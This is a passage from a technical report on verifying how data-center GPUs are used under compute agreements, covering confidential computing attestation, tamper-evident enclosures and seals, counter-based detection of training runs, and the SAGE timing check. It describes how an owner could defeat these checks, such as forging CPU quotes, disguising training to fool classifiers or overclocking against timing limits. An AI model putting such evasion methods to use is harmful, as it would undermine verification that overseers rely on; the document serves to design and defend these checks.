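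With existing hardware, a verifier can check that a GPU has not opened a session with another host by requiring one continuous session. Switching hosts requires a reset, which destroys the session keys. To prove that a session was unbroken, the monitor could use a temporary key like the one in Trask and colleagues' enclave, but replace it whenever the GPU session ended as well as at each boot. Finding the same key at noon and at six would show that the GPU had stayed in session throughout. NVIDIA already provides a program that keeps the driver loaded when no work is running, so an idle GPU need not lose its session.

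Frequent checks are not a substitute for this. Patidar and colleagues repeat their attestation about every 72 minutes, with a new nonce each time. If an owner needed 20 minutes in total to remove the GPUs and return them, they could use them for other work for about 52 minutes of every interval. Their system would reveal the removal in a different way. The enclave's disk is encrypted and a key service releases the key only after a successful attestation, so a verifier who ran the key service would have a record of every boot. The service also ties each enclave to the internet address it first connected from. That makes it harder for a stranger to copy the enclave to another site, but an owner who controls the whole network can give any machine in the building the same address.

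Sessions will sometimes break for innocent reasons. CENSUS found that a newer NVIDIA driver than the recommended one crashed the virtual machine, and the Blackwell testers rebooted between runs because earlier programs could leave a GPU in a faulty state. Each break leaves a period without evidence, but the verifier can total these periods. If a server with eight GPUs has two half-hour breaks in a 30-day month, at most 8 of its 5,760 GPU-hours are unaccounted for, or about 0.14%. An agreement could set an allowance and require an explanation for anything above it.

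If a seal shows that nobody has disconnected the GPUs from their host (discussed in the next section), they can't have been working in another server while a restart interrupted monitoring. The owner could still start the declared host without the monitor, so the seal works best together with a record of what the host booted.

### What two security studies found

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University tested a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s. Their software did not support several GPUs in one enclave, so they assigned a single GPU to each of the two virtual machines they examined. They first tested the barrier between the host and the GPU by reading all of the GPU's main block of control registers, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential computing mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values, and NVIDIA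 has not published what most registers do.

They then examined six paths by which data moves between the enclave and the GPU:

| Path | What they found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the control processor | Contents encrypted, but the queue information is readable and open to changes |
| Memory transfers through the control processor | Encrypted, but timing can reveal the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory errors | Encrypted, with a minor leak showing when errors occur |
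| Memory shared between CPU and GPU | Some queue information unprotected during setup, though signatures should block altered commands |
| Wiping of freed memory | Commands signed but readable, and the "finished" signal unprotected |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on the GPU | Unknown, because the software is closed |

In a 2026 conference talk, Gu and colleagues said that the mode secures bulk data, "but not always the context around it". They reported the findings to NVIDIA.

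Most of these weaknesses leak a cloud customer's private information. They matter less to a verifier, because the owner already knows what the GPUs are doing. The weakness in the command queue is more relevant to a verifier. The host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop the driver's commands by changing unencrypted pointers, and a monitor sends some of its queries to the GPU through the same driver. The study did not show that anyone could falsify a monitor's readings this way, but a verifier would want this tested before relying on the readings.

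CENSUS studied the attestation itself, using early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel Sapphire Rapids processors and H100s. The main procedures worked as intended. Its staff then tried to derive the reference values independently. They rebuilt Intel's quote-signing enclave from source code and got the same measurement as Intel's version. They also reproduced one of the boot measurements exactly. A Google tool let them confirm the measurement of the virtual machine's firmware, but Google does not publish the firmware's source code. They found no way to reproduce the measurement of Intel's TDX module, which isolates the enclave from the host.

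They also found that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each CPU's attestation key. Intel could therefore alter a quote and sign it again, and the certificates would still be valid. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but a rival government might disagree.

Intel's online service adds another party to trust. CENSUS advises clients to compare the token with the original quote, and reports finding a non-malicious bug in the service during its tests. A verifier can avoid the service by checking the quote directly against Intel's published certificates, as CENSUS did. Intel now supports a local program for checking the GPU, but the program still gets reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA.

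### Several GPUs: Hopper and Blackwell

One enclave can use several GPUs. NVIDIA's first releases for Hopper did not support this, but later Hopper software does, in a setting called Protected PCIe, and the 2026 Blackwell benchmarks ran models across eight B200s in one TDX enclave. Several governance papers still say that confidential computing is limited to one GPU.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) |
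|---|---|---|
| Several GPUs in one enclave | Yes, in Protected PCIe mode | Yes |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through a shared buffer | Encrypted, through a shared buffer |
| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted in Protected PCIe mode | Encrypted |

The difference in NVLink matters if the owner can reach the hardware. Gu and colleagues note that on Hopper, someone who intercepts the links or switches between GPUs may be able to read or change the data. On Blackwell, a device inserted into the link would capture only encrypted traffic, and an undeclared GPU should not be able to join the others without the right keys.

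A further change, Trusted I/O, would let the GPU read the enclave's memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link, without the shared buffer. The trusted part of the CPU would check the GPU's identity and measurements before giving it access. Linux gained initial support for the link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, but according to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's drivers for both GPU generations still used the shared buffer.

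All of this applies within one server. The Blackwell testers did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect. A later section discusses attestation across many servers, which is a separate problem.

### The cost in speed

A prover would have to run its declared work in confidential computing mode, so the slowdown affects whether it would accept this kind of monitoring. Measurements differ widely. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich found a small loss when an H100 ran language models (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025). Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues found a much larger one when an H100 kept swapping three models in and out of its memory, because each model has to cross the encrypted link every time it is loaded (*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, 2025).

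| Workload | Hardware | Loss of throughput | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running language models | H100 | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Swapping between three models of 7–8 billion parameters | One H100 | About 31–41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| Running Llama 3.1 8B | One H200, Intel TDX | 62.8% for single requests, 35.0% for batches of 64 | Schambach and colleagues |
| Running Qwen3-8B, standard software | One B200, Intel TDX | 34–39% | Blackwell benchmarks |
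| Running MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), tuned software | Four or eight B200s, Intel TDX | About 1.5% on four, 3% on eight | Blackwell benchmarks |
| Training models of about 40 billion parameters | Eight B200s, Intel TDX | 10–13% | Blackwell benchmarks |

The Blackwell figures come from Confidential.ai, a company in the confidential computing business, but its paper also explains why the results vary so much. Calculations inside the GPU run at nearly full speed. The delay comes from communication, and above all from the number of separate commands. Each command from the CPU takes about 12 microseconds longer with the mode on. In one test with Qwen3.5-9B, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation:

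185 commands × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

A step took 4.5 milliseconds without the mode and 6.8 with it, which closely matches the estimate. Software that bundles many commands into one avoids most of this slowdown.

Bundling does not remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which reduced NVLink bandwidth by roughly 10–18%. Training depends heavily on this traffic because the GPUs constantly combine their results, and the testers attribute the whole 10–13% loss in training speed to encrypting it. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported a far larger slowdown in earlier tests: training steps on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average when the GPUs had to encrypt and authenticate every message. Even with fewer, larger messages, training GPT-2-XL took about three times as long as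 without protection. The Blackwell results suggest that speed is no longer a strong objection within one server, though a 10% loss on a large training run is still expensive.

### An owner who holds the machine

Researchers with physical access to a server have defeated the attestation of current enclaves, and vendors exclude such attacks from their threat models. According to Nertney, NVIDIA protects only against "basic physical attacks", such as using a device to read traffic on the PCIe link.

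The exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer, because the cloud company would have to attack its own servers, risk its reputation and keep its staff quiet to read one customer's data. But a prover who owns the cluster has more to gain and can practice the attack on other servers first.

If the owner can forge the CPU's report, the verifier cannot trust the claim about the current session either. The owner could run an altered driver that holds a real session with a real GPU, and replace the monitor with a program that reports whatever the verifier wants to see. The GPU's signature would remain valid, so the verifier would still know that the chip is genuine, but not what it is doing. A continuous session would not help, because the false monitor could keep the same key through every interruption.

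A verifier can limit the damage remotely. It can accept quotes only from a list of declared CPUs, which makes a key stolen from any other machine useless. It can also require current firmware, because the quote includes a security version number. That requirement is useful even apart from stolen keys, since Gu and colleagues list a dozen published studies of flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX, and many of those flaws need updates to fix. But a key taken from a declared CPU with current firmware would pass both tests. Guarding against an owner with the skill to take such a key requires a physical enclosure around the CPU as well as the GPUs and the wiring between them.

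## Sealed enclosures: showing that the wiring has not changed

An enclosure can hold a GPU and its monitor together, so that the owner cannot move one without the other. It can also seal a whole server, so that removing a GPU leaves evidence. The most detailed proposal for sealing a GPU in with its monitor is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), described a secure processor in a securely assembled chassis. A three-part series of reports developed the idea in April 2025.

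### A GPU and its monitor in one box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes enclosures that each contain an AI chip, all of its memory and a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that sits between the chip and the outside world, checks the chip's work against a rule and signs the result. Guarantee processors in different enclosures can combine their records, so an owner could prove that a training run stayed below an agreed number of operations without revealing the exact figure.

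The owner can still move the box to another building and plug it into another host, but the guarantee processor goes with it and keeps checking. The verifier therefore only needs to know that nobody has opened the box, not where the GPU has been.

A guarantee processor is also easier to audit than a GPU because it is smaller and its design can be public. Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests comparing the published design with scans of randomly selected chips. Another option is to put three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each box and act on the majority result. A guarantee processor would need about 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power to recheck the work of one of the GPU's 192 processing blocks.

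The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by stopping the GPU if the owner fails to install an approved update every three months. Enforcement needs a stronger enclosure than monitoring. A tamper-evident box is enough for monitoring, because the verifier can reject a report on past use if the box shows damage. To enforce a rule on future use, the box must disable the GPU before an intruder can bypass the guarantee processor.

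### Sensors and what happens on opening

A common tamper sensor is a conductive mesh in the walls of the enclosure. A circuit continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill cuts the mesh. Petrie and Aarne recommend adding several other sensors, such as laser detectors, and letting each one trigger the tamper response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one part. A battery keeps the sensors working when the owner unplugs the machine.

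Physically unclonable functions (PUFs) can remove the need for a battery. A PUF is a physical object whose tiny manufacturing variations act as a fingerprint. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes meshes in which the fingerprint comes from differences in capacitance. The device measures these differences to derive a key that it needs to decrypt its other secrets. Drilling through the mesh changes the capacitance, so the device can no longer derive the key, even if the damage happened while the power was off. It is difficult to make the key sensitive to drilling but tolerant of normal changes in the environment.

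Deriving the key may take seconds, while an active sensor can respond in milliseconds. An attacker might therefore read secrets from a running device before its next PUF measurement, so Petrie and Aarne suggest using both PUFs and active sensors.

The FlexHEG design keeps the tamper response, which erases keys and can disable the chip, separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. A government would insist on this if it feared that a rival might switch off all its GPUs at once. Each device also sends a frequent "all OK" signal, and the verifier investigates any device that misses one. A power cut could also stop the signal, so someone may have to inspect the device in person.

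Cooling makes GPUs harder to enclose than most security devices. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and any hole for air or liquid is a possible way in for an attacker. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam that leaves no straight path to the inside, with a radio sensor to detect changes in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, the coolant could stay in a closed loop inside the box and transfer its heat to a second loop at the box's wall.

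### The interlock and the network card

In FlexHEG's interlock design, the guarantee processor has direct access to the only path by which data and instructions reach the GPU. It can read what the GPU receives without relying on the GPU's firmware, so the verifier doesn't need to know how the GPU works internally or trust the company that made it. The interlock can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved devices can read it, as a later section discusses. An owner who connected an extra GPU to the cable outside the box would receive only encrypted data.

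The interlock has to keep up with the GPU. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating a byte takes about 75 operations. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second, so the cost of protecting all its NVLink traffic would be

900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3%

of the chip's computing power. For PCIe traffic it would be about 0.5%, and for traffic between the chip and its memory about 11%. Specialized circuits could do the work instead of the GPU.

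Building an interlock into the GPU would require the chip maker's help. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the new chips would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after that work starts. They think a modified network card is more promising in the near term. A network card already sits between the GPU and other servers, can encrypt traffic, and can come from a different manufacturer.

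In a server like the DGX B300, the backend network card carries neither the host's commands nor the traffic among the eight GPUs. This matters less for very large training runs, because eight GPUs alone, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would need about 990 years to reach 10^26 operations. But the owner could bypass the backend card by sending data out through the host and its frontend network card. The enclosure would therefore have to cover the whole server, with a trusted card everywhere data can leave it.

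A network card can also read a GPU's memory directly, which would let the guarantee processor check calculations inside the server. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify these readings, because they pass through several other components. When they wrote in 2025, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode also blocked other companies' devices from reading GPU memory. A verifier who wanted both this kind of card and the CPU enclave would need NVIDIA to remove that restriction.

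### Prototypes and tests so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a complete FlexHEG device. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use from the outside. The prototype is an early version of a guarantee processor's sensor and does not include the interlock.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, August 2025) reported tests of a tamper response that physically destroys a GPU. The response destroyed the chip in four of eight trials, which used different arrangements on NVIDIA P100 hardware. The other four left it intact, merely dislodged or with no clear damage. The tests covered only the destruction, and the speaker left connecting it to a tamper sensor for later work. Such a device would also need safety approval before anyone could ship it or install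 it in a data center.

The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. It says in a job advertisement, posted on the forum LessWrong by jonathan h, that its product prevents changes as small as a nanometer to a chip, but there seems to be no published test of this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites TamperSec as an example of the enclosure approach but uses a design that does not depend on it.

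Petrie and Aarne estimated that adapting existing methods into a tamper-evident enclosure for data-center GPUs would take 2 to 10 person-years. They put the cost of a working FlexHEG system at $10 million to $100 million. For now, a verifier would have to use the simpler methods that already protect other equipment.

### Sealing a whole server

In a DGX B300, a verifier could put seals across the two sliding trays and the chassis, so that nobody could remove the GPUs without breaking one. The seals would have to be hard to copy as well as hard to remove, because an owner who could make a perfect replacement could break the original without being detected.

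Numbered seals are the simplest kind, but a skilled forger can print the same number on a new seal. More secure seals use a random pattern. Tolk's *Reflective particle technology for identification of critical components* describes tags that American researchers developed for counting nuclear weapons under arms control treaties. Each tag contains reflective particles at random positions, and an inspector compares its reflections with a stored record. The designers meant the tags to resist copying and transfer even after several years in the hands of "a very determined adversary". MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) suggests embedding the verifier's own electronics in clear resin containing such particles. This would reveal tampering that occurred after the device left the factory, but not tampering during manufacture.

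The International Atomic Energy Agency has adopted a seal with a unique etched pattern. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an inspector applying the seal attaches a special lens and light to a camera and takes three reference photos. On a later visit, an inspector takes new photos and compares them with the reference photos.

Engineers can use physical unclonable functions (PUFs) to make electronic seals. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, built one about the size of a credit card. Its film contains a circuit whose resistance changes if someone lifts, slides or removes the seal, and a digital reader can check the circuit (Machine Design).

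Sensors inside the chassis can detect tampering without a site visit. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* lists temperature, light, voltage, pressure and probe sensors, each of which detects a specific kind of attack. A light sensor, for example, would miss someone who opened the server in the dark.

Anti-tamper radio covers the whole inside of a chassis with one sensor. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, placed antennas inside a running 19-inch server and measured how radio waves traveled between them. A new object in the chassis changes the signal. Over 10 days, the system reliably detected needles 1 millimeter thick pushed 40 millimeters into the server. Moving fans also disturb the signal, and some parts of a chassis may get poor coverage. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*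 (2025) improved sensitivity and reliability by adding a surface whose reflections software can adjust.

| Method | What it detects | Who or what reads it | Can it report remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered seal | Opening of the joint it covers, unless someone forges a new seal | Inspector | No |
| Reflective-particle seal | Removal, transfer or replacement | Inspector with a camera and reference images | No |
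| PUF seal | Lifting, sliding or removal | Digital reader | Only with a trusted reader permanently attached |
| Conductive mesh | Cutting or drilling | Circuit inside the enclosure | Yes, while it has power |
| PUF mesh | Damage to the enclosure, even with the power off | The device, when it derives its key | Yes, because the device can no longer attest |
| Chassis sensors | One kind of attack each | Controller inside the server | Yes, if the controller signs its readings |
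| Anti-tamper radio | Objects or changes inside the chassis | Radio receiver inside the server | Yes, if the receiver signs its readings |

Remote methods require the verifier to trust more electronics than a simple seal does. If the owner can extract the controller's signing key, they can keep sending normal readings after opening the server. A simple seal has no key to steal, and cameras could watch it between visits, provided the owner can't replace the video.

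None of these methods protects a network cable outside the chassis. A seal on the plug shows that nobody has unplugged the cable, but the owner could cut it a meter away and connect it to something else. Links that leave the enclosure therefore need encryption, with an attested network card at each end.

### The argument against rewiring

Combining the enclosure with the enclave and attested firmware gives a verifier evidence about the times between checks. The verifier first registers each server. An inspector looks inside, records the identity keys of the CPUs and GPUs, confirms that the responding GPUs are the ones in the chassis, and applies the seals. From then on, the enclave on the host authenticates every GPU at short intervals and sends the verifier a joint report from the CPU and GPUs.

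| Step | What it establishes | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier registers every GPU | Each report comes from a known GPU in a known server | Nobody has copied an identity key |
| The enclave authenticates each GPU at short intervals | The GPU is in session with the declared host at each check | Nobody can forge the CPU's report |
| The devices attest their firmware | The monitor and GPU report accurately | The makers' keys are safe and the approved code has no exploitable flaw |
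| The enclosure is intact | No other host or undeclared GPU had a connection between checks, or alongside the declared one | Nobody can open and restore it without leaving a sign, and every link out of it ends at an attested device |

An owner who wanted to use the GPUs with another host between checks at noon and six o'clock would now have to open the chassis, reconnect the GPUs, put them back and restore every seal. The owner would also have to open the chassis to add a connection alongside the declared one, such as an extra cable into the NVLink switches, or to set up a relay in which a GPU in another room answers the enclave's checks over a long cable.

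If the owner leaves the chassis closed and restarts the declared host without the monitor, the reports stop and the monitor loses its temporary key, but the seals show no tampering. The verifier therefore knows that the same GPUs were in the same server throughout, and can calculate the most work they could have done during the gap in reports.

With ordinary seals, each day's reports are provisional until an inspector confirms that the seals are intact. If a seal is broken, the verifier must treat the whole period since the last good inspection as unobserved, because a broken seal doesn't show when it broke. A mesh that sends signed readings would shorten that period to minutes.

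The enclosure also protects the signing keys, so its failure could undermine all four steps. Even a perfect enclosure would not protect against flaws in the approved firmware or the chips, and registration covers only the GPUs the verifier knows about.

### Repairs and failed parts

GPUs break, and technicians normally open servers to replace them. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody ever reopen an enclosure, but the more GPUs it contains, the sooner one will fail. If each GPU had a 5% chance per year of needing a repair, the chance that an enclosure would need opening within a year would be 5% for one GPU, 34% for eight and 98% for the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack.

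At this rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 5,000 repairs a year, or 14 a day. An inspector would have to be stationed on site to attend each one. The alternative is to include spare GPUs and leave failed ones in place until a scheduled visit. If visits were three months apart, about 1,250 GPUs would be awaiting repair by the time of each visit. That is 1.25% of the cluster if the other GPUs in each server keep working, but nearly 10% if one failure stops all eight GPUs in a server. Petrie and Aarne expect spares to work better in the NVL72, where the GPUs communicate through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where each chip passes data to its neighbors and one failure disrupts the routes.

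Petrie and Aarne also call for rules that stop owners from using maintenance to disguise tampering. An agreement could require the owner to report the fault before anyone opens the server, and require an inspector or trusted camera to monitor the repair. The verifier would then remove the old GPU's key from the register, add the new one and apply fresh seals. If the enclosure uses a PUF mesh, opening it destroys the key, so the repaired server needs a new mesh and a new certificate.

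The verifier must also keep track of parts that leave. If the 5,000 GPUs an owner declared broken each year still worked, the owner could collect them in another building. The GPUs from one year would perform 10^26 operations in about 19 months. Inspectors should therefore take away GPUs declared broken or watch the owner destroy them.

### How long can reports be missing?

The work that GPUs can do during a gap in reporting is

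number of GPUs × useful operations per second × seconds unobserved.

A reasonable figure for one GPU is 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed at the precision common in training. Faster GPUs shorten the times below in proportion. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), frontier developers typically train on large numbers of chips, for example more than 100,000 H100s.

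| | 1,024 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in one unobserved hour | 1.5 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Unobserved time needed to reach 10^26 | About 68,000 hours (7.7 years) | About 700 hours (29 days) |
| Unobserved time needed to reach 1% of 10^26 | About 680 hours (28 days) | About 7 hours |

A verifier could tolerate a weekend without reports from the smaller cluster. The larger one could perform about 7 × 10^24 operations in those 48 hours, or 7% of the threshold.

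The total unobserved time matters more than the length of any one gap, because an owner can save a partly trained model and continue training it later. An agreement should therefore limit the total unobserved GPU-hours across all of a prover's clusters. The threshold of 10^26 operations corresponds to about 69 million GPU-hours, whether they come from one large cluster or a hundred small ones. With 100,000 GPUs, just under two unobserved hours a day would be enough to reach it in a year.

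Normal interruptions would use up little of the threshold. If every server in the larger cluster had two half-hour breaks a month, the gaps would add up to about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a year, less than 2% of the threshold. A rule with a lower threshold would need stricter limits, because the same breaks would exceed a threshold of 10^24 operations within eight months.

These figures assume that the verifier knows when a gap occurred. In the earlier example of checks every 72 minutes, with no enclosure or proof of a continuous session, the owner could use 52 minutes of each interval without missing a report. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs could reach 10^26 operations in about 40 days.

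### An owner with years to practice

No enclosure is known to withstand a state that can buy copies and study them for years. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they find it hard to estimate the cost per device. In April 2025, only four devices on sale had the highest FIPS 140 rating, all made by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, but attackers had broken an older IBM device and, reportedly, some Cold War seals. The makers of the current devices also keep many details of their defenses secret. A FlexHEG enclosure would have a public design so that rivals could trust it, so attackers would know more about its defenses.

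The usual reply is that an owner who wants to cheat secretly must avoid detection every time. MIRI argues that this reverses the situation in ordinary computer security, where an attacker needs only one successful break-in. Petrie and Aarne similarly think that breaking old-fashioned seals on a large share of a data center's GPUs would be hard to hide.

The number of enclosures supports this reply. Reaching 10^26 operations within a year takes about 7,900 GPUs, so the owner would have to open and restore roughly 990 servers with eight GPUs each. If each opening had an independent 0.5% chance of leaving a sign that inspectors later found, the owner's chance of escaping detection would be less than 1%. If the chance per server were 0.1%, the owner's chance of escaping would be about 37%. Both figures assume that inspectors eventually check every server. A later section considers how many they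 need to check.

But the chances may not be independent. If years of practice produce a method that leaves no visible sign, it will probably work on all 990 servers. The verifier can combine different kinds of seals and sensors to make it less likely that one method defeats them all. Inspectors can also take some enclosures to a laboratory and dismantle them, and the owner can't know what they will find. MIRI considers this a strong deterrent but is unsure whether it would give the verifier the advantage against the most sophisticated supply-chain attacks.

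A government that is willing to be caught could open every server on the same day and use 100,000 GPUs to perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Inspectors who check the seals every three months would discover this too late, so the verifier would need a remote alarm, inspectors on site or enclosures that disable the GPUs when opened.

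## Monitoring GPU use with and without a trusted host

An intact enclosure shows that the GPUs stayed connected to their declared host, but the owner could still have used them for a forbidden training run. The verifier therefore also needs a monitor that can distinguish training from permitted work. One kind of monitor reads counters built into the GPU, and depends on an enclave and attested firmware to keep the readings accurate. Another kind, which doesn't require the verifier to trust the host or the GPU, sends the GPU a task and measures how long the answer takes.

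### Recognizing training from nine counters

Rahman and Tajdari tested a counter-based monitor on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. They recorded 1,404 runs: 867 of training, 352 of inference (using a finished model) and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulations and video processing. They disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

Their program groups the once-a-second readings of the nine counters into overlapping 30-second windows. For each window it calculates 166 statistics, such as averages, variation and how regularly the readings repeat. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window as training or not by combining the trees' votes.

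The program needs patterns over time because training and inference can look alike on a simpler measure, arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations per byte of memory traffic. The researchers tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 had an arithmetic intensity within the range typical of training.

Energy use is harder to disguise. Inference runs data forward through the model, while training also works backward to calculate how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as inference on it. An owner can spread this energy use over a longer time, but can only reduce it by training less.

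| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All workloads, disguised and undisguised | 98.2% accuracy |
| Undisguised work on a GPU model that the classifier had not seen | Over 99% accuracy |
| Disguised training on several GPUs, with a disguise it had not seen | At least 99.6% detected |
| The hardest disguises it had not seen | 43–87% detected |

In the overall test, the classifier missed 1.1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. The disguises hardest to detect came from testers who knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. After the researchers retrained it on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. A verifier should therefore keep the classifier secret and update it often. Each update changes the monitor's measurement, so the verifier would also have to update the reference value.

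A detection rate of 43% could still be useful against a large run, which would occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks. If permitted work sets off the alarm in 3% of readings and disguised training in 43%, the difference would be clear across a cluster. But 43% is an average over several variants of one disguise, and an owner would choose the variant that worked best. Errors would also tend to repeat across GPUs, because they would all be running the same disguise.

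It is also unclear how well the results apply to a real cluster. The tests ran on single servers with at most eight GPUs and did not include services that answer many users at once. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs doing only permitted work, a 3.1% false alarm rate would mean that about 310 GPUs are wrongly flagged at any moment. The verifier can lower this number by raising the alarm threshold, but it would then miss more training.

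### Protecting the readings

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a working system would need to keep the owner from falsifying the readings:

| Protection | What the owner could do without it | How the verifier could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| A tamper-resistant path for reading the counters | Return false values to the monitor | Attested GPU firmware, or an enclave where the monitor meets that firmware |
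| Signed telemetry | Substitute readings from permitted work, or resend old ones | A signing key rooted in the hardware, with a fresh nonce in each report |
| Secure boot of the monitor | Install a classifier that labels everything as inference | Measurements that cover the program and the classifier's parameters |

A separate power meter can provide a partial check on the counters. The researchers compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug on a desktop computer with an RTX 5080. For ordinary work, they found that

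power at the wall ≈ 0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 watts

with a typical error of 38 watts. Suppose that a GPU draws 300 watts but altered firmware reports 150. The formula predicts 222 watts at the wall, while the meter would show about 367. A difference of 145 watts is nearly four times the typical error, so the verifier would probably notice. An understatement of 20 watts would be lost in the normal variation.

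The same formula may not work in a server with eight GPUs, where fans, CPUs and drives use much more power. The verifier would also have to measure how accurate the counters are in normal use. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), NVIDIA states ±5% accuracy for power readings on two much older GPU generations, but gives no figure for the A100's total-energy counter.

Using an enclave may limit which counters the monitor can read. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference lists disabled counters and debugging tools among an enclave's basic properties. Chip makers restrict counters because they can leak secrets. For CPUs, Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues write that Intel restricts access to an enclave's performance counters, which makes unusual behavior harder to detect, while AMD lets the host read them, which can expose the enclave's data. The researchers propose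 a compromise, TEEcorrelate, which alters the counters statistically so that the host can still monitor the enclave but learns less about its secrets.

A verifier would need to confirm that the monitor can access all nine GPU readings in confidential computing mode. The classifier would probably need retraining too, because the mode's encryption and delays could change the PCIe readings and the pattern of idle time.

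### More detailed counters

Some monitors read counters for each kernel, a small program that the GPU runs, such as a matrix multiplication. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses such counters to check claims about a model's size. The number of operations in a matrix multiplication and the amount of data it loads depend on the model's dimensions. The checking software searches for a model that would contradict the claim but still fit the counters, and rejects the claim if it finds one.

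This method can check that a model is at least a certain size, which a customer could use to confirm that a cloud company is running the large model they paid for. It can also check that a model is no larger than a maximum size, which a regulator might set. The tests used claimed sizes 25% below or above the model's actual size.

The setup instructions for sept-usc's published code, *Wave*, list an NVIDIA GPU, CUDA and NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Compute, as requirements, but do not mention an enclave, attested firmware or tamper-evident hardware. The instructions are for repeating the experiments on one's own machine. If the prover owns the GPUs, the method would need the same three protections as the simpler monitor, because the owner could alter the profiler's output just as easily.

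Collecting this detail also slows computation. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead at 1,200–5,300%. At 1,200%, a calculation that normally takes one second takes 13. The overhead is this high because Nsight Compute is designed for finding faults in kernels, not for running continuously. A verifier could instead use the profiler for spot checks. Profiling a random 0.1% of the work would add 1.2–5.3% to the total running time.

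*ShadowScope* (2025) compares a kernel's behavior with a trusted reference run to detect attacks on GPU programs. If the prover has declared exactly which program it will run, a verifier could adapt this method by running the program on its own GPU and looking for differences in behavior. To check which data and model were used, the verifier would have to recompute samples of the computation from recorded traffic, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* proposes (discussed in a later section).

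### An early timing check: SAGE

Before NVIDIA's GPUs could attest their own state, researchers looked for ways to check them with software alone. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023), in *SAGE*, used an Intel SGX enclave on the host to check an A100. The check has four steps:

1. The enclave loads a checking program into the GPU and sends it a random challenge.
2. The program calculates a checksum of its own code, reading the code in an order that depends on the challenge. It uses all of the GPU's processing units, so that nothing else can run at full speed alongside it.
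3. The enclave calculates the same checksum on the CPU, and checks both the GPU's answer and the time it took.
4. If both are right, the enclave and the GPU agree on a secret key, and from then on the GPU accepts only commands that carry proof of that key.

An altered program would take longer to produce the original's checksum because it would have to do extra work. In the main experiment, the GPU took 494.1 milliseconds on average. The researchers set the limit at 496.4 milliseconds, which would cause a false alarm about 0.5% of the time. Adding one instruction to the program's 428-instruction loop raised the average to 497.7 milliseconds, above the limit.

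An owner could defeat such a narrow limit by raising the GPU's clock speed. A 1% increase would save about 4.9 milliseconds, more than the 3.6 milliseconds the extra instruction added. SAGE was not meant to stop this, since Ivanov and colleagues assume that the verifier knows the GPU's exact model and clock speed, and that the attacker is a remote hacker who can change software but not hardware.

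The method had practical problems too. On the Intel server, the CPU needed 102 seconds to calculate the checksum that the GPU produced in half a second. To stop an attacker from running an altered copy elsewhere in memory, the program also had to modify its own code. With that defense, it used only 75% of the GPU's capacity, which left room for an attacker's instructions.

Hardware attestation has since taken over SAGE's main function on NVIDIA's data-center GPUs. SAGE's timing check still has the advantage of not depending on a secret key inside the GPU that an owner could extract. Ivanov and colleagues suggest combining the two so that an attacker would have to defeat both.

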